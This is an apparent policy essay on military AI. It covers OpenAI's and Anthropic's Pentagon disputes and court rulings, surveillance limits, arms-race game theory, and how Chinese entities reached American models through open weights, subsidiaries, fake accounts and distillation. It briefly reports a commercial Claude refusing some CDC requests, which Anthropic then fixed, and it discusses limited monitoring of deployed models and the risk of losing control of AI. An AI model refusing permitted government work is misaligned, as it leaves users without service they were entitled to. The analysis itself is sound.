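OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons is firmer in its announcement than in its contract. The contract forbids the Department to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Department wrote the directive and can rewrite it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers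 to the January 2023 version, and that a model available only through the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon. The post answers the second point convincingly, since a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does.

OpenAI's best protection is therefore technical. It says it retains "full discretion" over its classifiers and other safeguards, and if so, it could block a use that the law permits. Anthropic had less control over its military model than OpenAI claims to have. Lin found that Claude Gov's monitoring could not intervene, and that Anthropic could not see the monitoring results or directly observe how the Department used the model. The Department blacklisted Anthropic partly because it might interfere with operations, then hired OpenAI, which by its own account kept more power to interfere.

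On March 2, OpenAI and the Department added a clause that forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause covers personal data that the government buys, which closes the loophole of greatest concern in the guest post. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for dispute. An agency that taps an undersea cable to find terrorists may also pick up millions of Americans' messages, which the government calls incidental collection.

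The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a minimum standard that will look less reliable as AI improves, because a model can draw new conclusions from data the government obtained legally. It adds that company red lines are mostly signaling unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them up. By that standard, OpenAI's amendment improved the contract, but outsiders can't judge the technical safeguards because OpenAI has published little about them.

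### The rulings of August and September

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On August 27, Lin, a judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated the supply-chain law. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. In court, the government backed away from this claim. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The government was left arguing that the Department could no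 longer trust a company that had criticized it in the press. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but observed that it shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't use old versions forever.

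The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They conflict on free speech. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Department had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Lin's reading explains more of what happened, because a contract dispute would explain why the Department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth forbade a contractor to use it for work unrelated to the military.

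On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply.

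### Whether a supplier should limit a military

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected officials, not companies, should run wars. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed what it says was the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The appeals court majority took the same view, writing that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

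There is some evidence for the operational risk. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked to fix the problem and nothing in the record suggests malice. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, the military was right to object, since an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an official said that the red lines had large gray areas and that negotiating each use separately was unworkable.

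Anthropic's best argument is that it only sold a product with two known limits. The Department accepted those limits in 2025 and could have bought from another supplier when it changed its mind. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose its supplier. The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to stop buying Claude, but they don't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every firm that works with the military.

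Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, said that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This matters for accountability because a supplier is one of the few outsiders who know anything about how an army uses AI. But a company's veto would be a poor substitute for public control, since nobody elected the company either. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that companies began setting such limits because there were no clear public rules, and that contracts can't fill that gap.

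In the most public dispute yet over military AI, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic objected to weapons research for the US military, so they did not argue about whether faster weapons research is harmful. According to Axios, the Pentagon's demand explicitly included weapons development. Anthropic refused only surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it had offered research even on autonomous weapons. The US Army laboratory's guided munition would have crossed neither of Anthropic's red lines.

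### Protections for Americans and for foreigners

Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, and OpenAI's protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, as Rosen observes.

American law makes a similar distinction. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) explains that the Fourth Amendment protects domestic communications from government surveillance. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorize the government to intercept the communications of non-Americans abroad. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest American intelligence partners, are generally treated similarly to Americans. French and Brazilian citizens get less protection, even though both countries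 are democracies.

The best defense of the distinction is that surveillance at home threatens accountability. If a government can identify every critic, the critics may stop organizing, and voters may lose the ability to remove it. The NSA does less damage to American democracy when it reads a Brazilian's messages, because the Brazilian does not live under American police or vote in American elections. This is a good reason to give Americans extra protection, but it does not justify giving foreigners none. The Brazilian can still suffer if the NSA passes the messages to Brazil's police or uses them for blackmail.

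Defenders also argue that states need foreign intelligence, for instance to detect an attack before it happens, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. This need justifies watching foreign armies and suspected terrorists, but not obviously collecting everyone's messages. A company that can distinguish mass surveillance from targeted surveillance in the United States can also do so abroad.

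A further defense is that every capable state spies on foreigners, so an American company that refused to help would only weaken its own side. Irion's proposals partly address this. She wants the European Union to insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as it protects Americans', and she wants binding international rules on privacy. Under a reciprocal agreement, neither side would have to restrain itself alone. Human rights law, which protects people whatever their nationality, is another possible standard.

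The same gap weakens the claim that democratic governments are accountable for how they use weapons. Most people killed by American munitions are foreigners, who cannot vote an American president out of office. They depend on American voters, journalists and soldiers to object for them, which sometimes happens, but only when those Americans know what their government is doing. An elected American government organized the 1954 coup in Guatemala in secret, for example.

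The limit on autonomous weapons is different because it applies regardless of the target. Anthropic justified it mainly by reliability, but another reason, suggested in the guest post, would still apply if models became more reliable. A fully robotic army would obey orders to shoot protesters or begin a genocide, which human soldiers can refuse. That reason supports keeping people in control of weapons in every country, including democracies, since they might not remain democratic.

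### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The US military began using Claude in connection with operations in 2024, according to a D.C. Circuit order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Two uses in early 2026 drew particular attention.

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. A senior official told Axios that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, and that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about it in a way that implied disapproval, because people were shot during the raid. Anthropic denied discussing the operation with any partner beyond routine technical matters. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of its technology during active operations. But according to Lin's order, Amodei told the Department before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object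 to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

The evidence that the military used Claude in the raid is fairly strong, although much of it comes from officials who were in a dispute with the company. None of these sources describes what Claude did. It could have summarized intercepted messages, helped plan the assault or done something trivial.

The public evidence on Iran is more limited. Rosen cites reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude in its war there, even as Hegseth was removing Anthropic from its systems. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* gives the military's position that people make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean Claude, another model or older targeting software. The military's position also gives little indication of how long officers spend checking a model's recommendations.

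Anthropic could not have reviewed either use, because it cannot see the Department's prompts. Military commanders and lawyers could have, as could the Department's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies, if they got the records. It is not publicly known whether any of them examined Claude's part in the operations.

### How far courts and Congress can check classified use

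The litigation is evidence that democratic governments are accountable users. A company sued the president and the secretary of war during a war, obtained their officials' emails and won an order against them within six months. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs in its support. A Chinese developer that refused the People's Liberation Army could not expect such legal recourse or support.

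But both courts were reviewing how the government treated a supplier, not what the military did with Claude. Judges are also reluctant to interfere in a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Foreign victims have even less chance in court. In 2010 the same court refused to hear a suit over a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan destroyed by American missiles in 1998, because it considered the decision to attack a political question.

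Secret surveillance is hard to challenge in court because people usually have to show that the government harmed them, and they can't easily do that if the program is classified. Astral Codex Ten notes that courts have largely declined on such grounds to rule on the president's claimed power to authorize foreign intelligence surveillance.

Congress has stronger tools than the courts. It can hold closed hearings, withhold funding and turn a company's red line into a law that binds every supplier. It has made little use of them here. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy rather than statute, and the Department and OpenAI negotiated their safeguards without congressional oversight, as Rosen points out. Hegseth notified congressional committees, as one of the supply-chain laws required, but according to Lin's order, his letters did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered.

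Weapons research is easier for Congress to check than a classified operation. Congress votes on money for weapons programs every year, its auditors review the largest ones, and a Pentagon testing office reports to it on whether they work. Secret programs get less scrutiny, but Congress must still fund them. This is a reason to help the Army laboratory rather than, say, an intelligence agency. Faster development weakens this oversight, because a munition that takes 8 months to develop could be finished between two annual budgets, while one that takes 24 months will come up in at least two.

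### OpenAI's oversight initiative

OpenAI has acknowledged that accountability needs help to keep up with AI. In its July principles, it wrote that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". On August 18 it announced a program for the bodies that supervise national security agencies. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes the program. OpenAI argues that small teams using methods designed for paper records can't review systems that work at machine speed.

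Over the following year, OpenAI plans to give institutions that oversee the government $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also pilot tools that let authorized reviewers examine the records behind a decision made with AI, including what the model received, what it produced and which other software it used. For example, a reviewer might discover that a model had recommended a target based on an outdated map. The institutions would keep control of the evidence and findings, and OpenAI says it should not oversee the government itself.

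This could make an inspector general who already has the records much more effective. But it gives nobody a new right to see them, and the tools would not help if an agency keeps poor records or withholds them. The sum is also small, at 2.5 percent of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award. Because part of it is credits, overseers may come to depend on the company whose products they are supposed to examine. OpenAI plans to make the tools work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would reduce that dependence.

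### How democratic the United States is

The accountability premise also depends on the condition of American democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to measure this by asking several thousand experts to rate features of each country's politics, such as whether the government obeys court rulings. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections and the limits on the executive.

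V-Dem's March 2026 report found that the United States' democracy score fell by about a quarter during 2025. It reclassified the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral one, for the first time in more than fifty years. An electoral democracy holds genuine elections but has weaker checks on the government between them. The argument for helping democratic militaries relies on those checks, and the score fell mainly because they weakened, rather than because of changes to elections.

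Critics doubt that expert ratings can measure such changes well. In a 2024 article, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared the ratings with more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide democratic decline over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that leaders can weaken courts and the press without changing how often incumbents lose, and that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts. Both sides were writing about the world before 2025, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the recent American figure is right. Lin's conclusion that the government had illegally punished a critic is consistent with a decline, though her ruling also shows that some checks still worked.

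The United States remains far more democratic than China, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. That is enough to support the claim that the US government is more accountable than China's, at least to its own citizens. But it doesn't show that misuse will be rare, because V-Dem's index measures how a country governs itself, not how carefully it treats people abroad or supervises secret operations.

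A government's rating can also change faster than its arsenal. If a developer helps with weapons research because a government is accountable, the developer is relying on that government and its successors to stay accountable for as long as the weapon is in use.

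## Whether strengthening one side makes others safer

An elected government can use its weapons justly and still make the world more dangerous by acquiring them, because its rivals may arm in response. In the hypothetical calculation for the Army laboratory's munition, that response led to 40 deaths, and helping the laboratory would have done net harm if it had led to more than 75. The case for a democratic military lead therefore depends on rivals responding mildly or giving up.

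In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained why a state that protects itself often makes other states less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. A family can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbors, but states often can't protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade. The British considered Germany's new fleet an offensive weapon and often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany. A government's good intentions don't solve the problem, because it can't bind its successors and rivals have to plan for them too.

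### A race that neither side wants

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or accelerate their weapons research with AI. The table scores how secure each country ends up, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
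| **United States accelerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States scores 1 by holding back and 2 by accelerating. The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both armies would have the munition after 8 months instead of 24, and neither would have gained on the other.

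This version holds only if each side wants a lead even over a rival that has held back, finds falling behind worse than racing, and cannot make a binding agreement with the other. Jervis adds that accelerating is the only rational choice if the game is played once. If it repeats indefinitely, a state that accelerates today can expect its rival to do so tomorrow, so holding back may be the better choice. Military rivalries last for decades, but repetition encourages restraint only if each side can see what the other is doing, and much weapons research is secret.

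If a developer helped both armies equally, it would leave both in the race with a score of 2 each, so the security dilemma is not a reason to grant the Chinese institute's request.

### When a lead deters

If two of China's scores change, China gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by accelerating when the United States accelerates. The bottom row of the table then reads 4, 2 and 2, 1. The United States still accelerates, but China's best reply is to hold back. This gives the United States a stable lead and leaves it much better off than in the race, while China is no worse off.

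China would score lower for racing if it had no hope of catching up, and higher for holding back if it expected to be safe in second place. Advocates of a democratic lead need some combination of these conditions, but the two work against each other, because a lead big enough to make racing hopeless would also make second place frightening. The game also leaves out a third choice, attacking before the other side's lead is complete.

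### Offense, defense and warning time

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended mainly on two variables. One is whether offense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If defense has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. If offense has the advantage, both sides have a reason to strike first.

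Leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can matter more than the truth. In 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses, so they rushed to mobilize. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals its plans by what it buys. The situation is worst when offense has the advantage and states can't tell the weapons apart, and Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. The dilemma is milder when states can't tell them apart but defense has the advantage, as in most periods of history. If states can tell them apart but offense has the advantage, they can arm without threatening each other, though aggression is still possible. States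 are safest when they can tell the weapons apart and defense has the advantage.

Nobody knows which side AI will favor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would deprive a country of its nuclear deterrent. Others think countermeasures would prevent this. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that uncertainty has already prompted several countries to invest heavily, and that policymakers may overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little.

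Faster weapons research makes other countries less safe, whoever does it, because it gives them less warning. According to Jervis, a peaceful state can keep its forces small if it can count on having time to react, and it often has that time because offensive weapons usually take a long time to acquire and are hard to hide. If a munition takes 8 months to develop instead of 24, other countries have at most 8 months to notice it and prepare, and a state that can't count on a warning has to arm in advance.

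### Whether defensive help is different

OpenAI's policy is a good test of Jervis's second variable, because the company thinks that whether an operation is offensive or defensive depends on its "purpose, context, and intended effects". The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga took a similar view in disarmament talks between the world wars, saying that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". If they are right, rivals cannot tell a defensive military AI program from an offensive one, and the dilemma will be severe unless defense has a clear advantage.

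An AI model is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since the same model can plan either an invasion or an evacuation. Weapons are easier to classify, by whether they help more in attack or in defense. Some cases are unclear, but Jervis quotes the British foreign secretary Sir John Simon, who argued that a boundary can be blurred and still have territory clearly on one side or the other. Fortifications and fixed guns can't advance into another country. Short-range aircraft threaten neighbors less than long-range ones do, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

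Defensive weapons sometimes make other countries less safe. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops. A shield that protected a country's cities from nuclear missiles would be even more alarming, because that country could strike first without fearing retaliation. A developer would therefore have to judge each weapon in context, though OpenAI already reviews national security work case by case.

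A bigger weakness of OpenAI's test is that a rival can't observe an American program's purpose or intended effects, though it has a better chance of learning a missile's range. A developer that wanted to alarm other countries less could favor weapons whose visible features make them poor tools for invasion, and say so publicly. OpenAI seems to lean this way in practice. Its project with Anduril was about stopping drones, and the allied work it lists is mostly cyber defense and biodefense, but it has not committed to limiting itself to defensive work.

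Suppose the Army's munition is a long-range missile and the developer could speed up a short-range interceptor instead. In the same invented units as before, the interceptor deters less, preventing 70 deaths instead of 100, but the rival's response causes 10 deaths instead of 40. If misuse still causes 10 deaths and leaks cause 15, the interceptor prevents 70 − 35 = 35 deaths on balance, the same as the missile. The interceptor is also less risky. If deterrence turned out to be half as strong as expected, the interceptor would prevent as many deaths as it caused, while the missile would cause 15 more than it prevented.

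### The critics of a democratic lead

The best-known objections to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies concern the race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) or the artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might precede it. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. Tegmark considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also thinks that if the West pursues Amodei's plan, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will neglect safety.

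In the table, Tegmark's claim would turn the American 4 into something worse than a 1. It depends on the risk of losing control of AI, about which experts disagree. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid taking a position on how likely that is. They start from the racers' own assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

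- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centers.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). A state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. For this reason, they think inspections could work even if they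 were far from perfect.

That result comes from the large gap between 10 and 1, which is plausible for superintelligence but not for a guided munition. Suppose instead that holding back together is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, racing together 2, and holding back while the other state races 1. Each state would still prefer mutual restraint, but should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable.

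In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) also disputes the case for a lead, on the grounds that it would be brief. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for such a short advantage. A developer could accept this and still supply the Army under strict regulation. But a lead that disappears within months also won't persuade China to accept second place. The best reply is that a lead in test scores is different from a lead in weapons, and an army that quickly used better models to finish weapons designs might stay ahead for longer. Faster weapons research is meant to produce that longer lead, which is also what China would have most reason to fear.

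Advocates of a lead also argue that it could make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could slow down at the crucial moment and use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead that way. They are not certain China would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving at explosive speed.

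These criticisms are a strong case against racing to superintelligence but a weaker one against working for an army, because a contract with the Army laboratory contributes to that race only indirectly, for instance by bringing the developer money or political support.

### If nobody answers restraint

One reply to the critics is that the United States might hold back alone and score 1. Britain and France were fairly relaxed about their own armaments between the wars, partly because they expected defense to dominate again. Jervis thinks both sides could easily have felt secure if Germany had been content with the status quo, but Germany wasn't, and it developed blitzkrieg tactics to break through the other side's defenses.

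How much a country risks by waiting depends on how strong it already is. When Americans argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. A country with a large margin of safety can hold back, see what its rival does and respond later. The United States can probably take that chance with one conventional munition, but Taiwan probably cannot. There is also some reason to hope that China would reciprocate restraint, since Rendall and colleagues find that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though it may start if it believes the United States is racing.

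One company's refusal differs from national restraint. If another supplier steps in, the United States accelerates anyway, so the refusal neither leaves the country vulnerable nor gives China a reason to hold back. Governments, or at least the whole industry, would have to act to reach the outcome where both sides score 3.

### What it would take to reassure a rival

A government might also keep its lead but try to make rivals fear it less. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. In the second game, this would raise China's score for accepting second place.

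Promises alone would do little to reassure a rival, because an aggressive government could make the same promises, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break them. A penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and new leaders might not share the old ones' intentions. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary. They therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible to destroy a rival state. They admit that no available measure would fully reassure a country that was sure the United States would gain such power and use it. But real governments are uncertain about both, and a little reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

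Developers would have to take part, because foreign militaries don't see them as neutral businesses. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. Executives' writing therefore matters. Amodei hoped in his essay that democratic superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders could reasonably read that as a wish for the end of their own government.

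One of the paper's proposals is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. A model might then refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, even if American officials ordered it to. This rule would conflict with terms that permit all lawful use whenever the operation was legal under American law, so a developer could keep the rule only if the government wanted it too. China would also need a way to check that the model on classified American networks followed the rule.

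A developer can do more on its own when it chooses among customers. Jervis observes that a world power is inevitably able to harm many other countries far more than they can harm it. The same munition will therefore usually alarm more countries if it is owned by the United States than by a small state that could never invade its neighbors. This is a reason to help a threatened small democracy before helping the US Army. But the United States has promised to defend some of those small states, and it may need long-range weapons to reach them in time. Jervis notes that such commitments often force peaceful countries to arm like aggressors. A developer that helps the US Army for this reason should ask which commitment the munition would serve, and whether a less threatening weapon could serve it equally well.

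## Whether help to an ally can be kept from a rival

A developer that helps the US Army laboratory and refuses the Chinese institute has to keep both its model and the weapon design that the Army produces with it out of China. If the institute gets either one, the Army's lead shrinks, and the developer may have sped up a program it refused to help.

Chinese developers have mostly reached American models through the public market, where a company that supplies the Army also sells similar models to millions of people and businesses. The Army's contract is usually a smaller risk, because a model on a classified network has a limited number of vetted users. Refusing the Army would not close the public market, so most leaks do more to undermine the company's refusal to help China than to weaken the case for helping the Army.

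### The Llama case

Developers cannot vet everyone who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. Meta released its Llama models this way. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters article from November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted one. Six researchers had described the work in a paper that June. Some of them belonged to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

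The researchers took an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They hoped it would later also help with strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The paper reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how the researchers measured performance or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The researchers used only 100,000 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because a developer needs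 trillions of tokens to build a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that. But the Meta model they started with was also old. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* (2024) points out that Meta had reached Llama 3.2 by the time the story broke.

Meta said that any use by China's People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Its terms did prohibit military use, espionage and weapons development. But Meta can't take back a model that somebody has downloaded, so neither these terms nor its list of governments approved for security work can stop a rival from using it.

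A second paper, by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, came closer to weapons research. It described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft. The United States has designated the company as tied to the PLA. Pomfret and Pang also quote a commentary in the PLA's newspaper on how AI could "accelerate the research and development of weapons and equipment". Neither research paper shows that Llama shortened the development of a weapon.

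American open weights probably matter less to the PLA now, because it has good Chinese models to choose from. Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters, counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations that year that mentioned DeepSeek. If Meta released another open model today, the Chinese institute would benefit only to the extent that it suited the institute's work better than DeepSeek's models. The armed group can download DeepSeek's open models too, and no American policy can prevent that.

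### Subsidiaries and resale

A company that keeps its weights private can at least choose its customers. Anthropic already refused customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese firms kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from regions it does not serve, wherever the company operates. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an observer who called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic was concerned that subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications.

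TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which is consistent with the figure Amodei later gave.

Anthropic did not at first explain how it would check who owned a customer, as Particle News' *Anthropic expands ban to block majority-owned Chinese and other restricted-region firms* noted. Under a policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, Anthropic considers both a user's location and a company's ownership, and it can check a user's identity if access looks suspicious. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying themselves with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. A passport is poor evidence for these checks because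 it shows neither where people live nor who owns their employer.

Majority ownership is a definite test but only a rough guide to control. A Chinese arms firm with a 49 percent stake and a cooperative partner might run a company that passes. The test also excludes a Chinese-owned restaurant chain in Singapore, even though no one there is trying to obtain weapons.

Resale adds another difficulty, because a developer that sells through a cloud provider depends on the provider to know who the final customer is. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to access Claude. Anthropic responded by doing more to detect such access.

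Not all of Anthropic's competitors had adopted the same rule. The same month, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). These were ordinary sales that required no evasion. Anthropic's ban therefore denies those units only what Claude does better than GPT or Gemini, much as the Army loses little when one company refuses to supply the Pentagon and another is ready to do so.

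### False identities

An ownership rule also depends on customers telling the truth. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Stricter identity checks would catch some of these accounts, but they would also reduce privacy and convenience for every honest customer.

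A developer that can recognize ByteDance may still be unable to tell which of its other users are American. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner, anywhere, use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic replied that it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone. Telling users apart would be much easier on a military network, where the customer has already vetted them.

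### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

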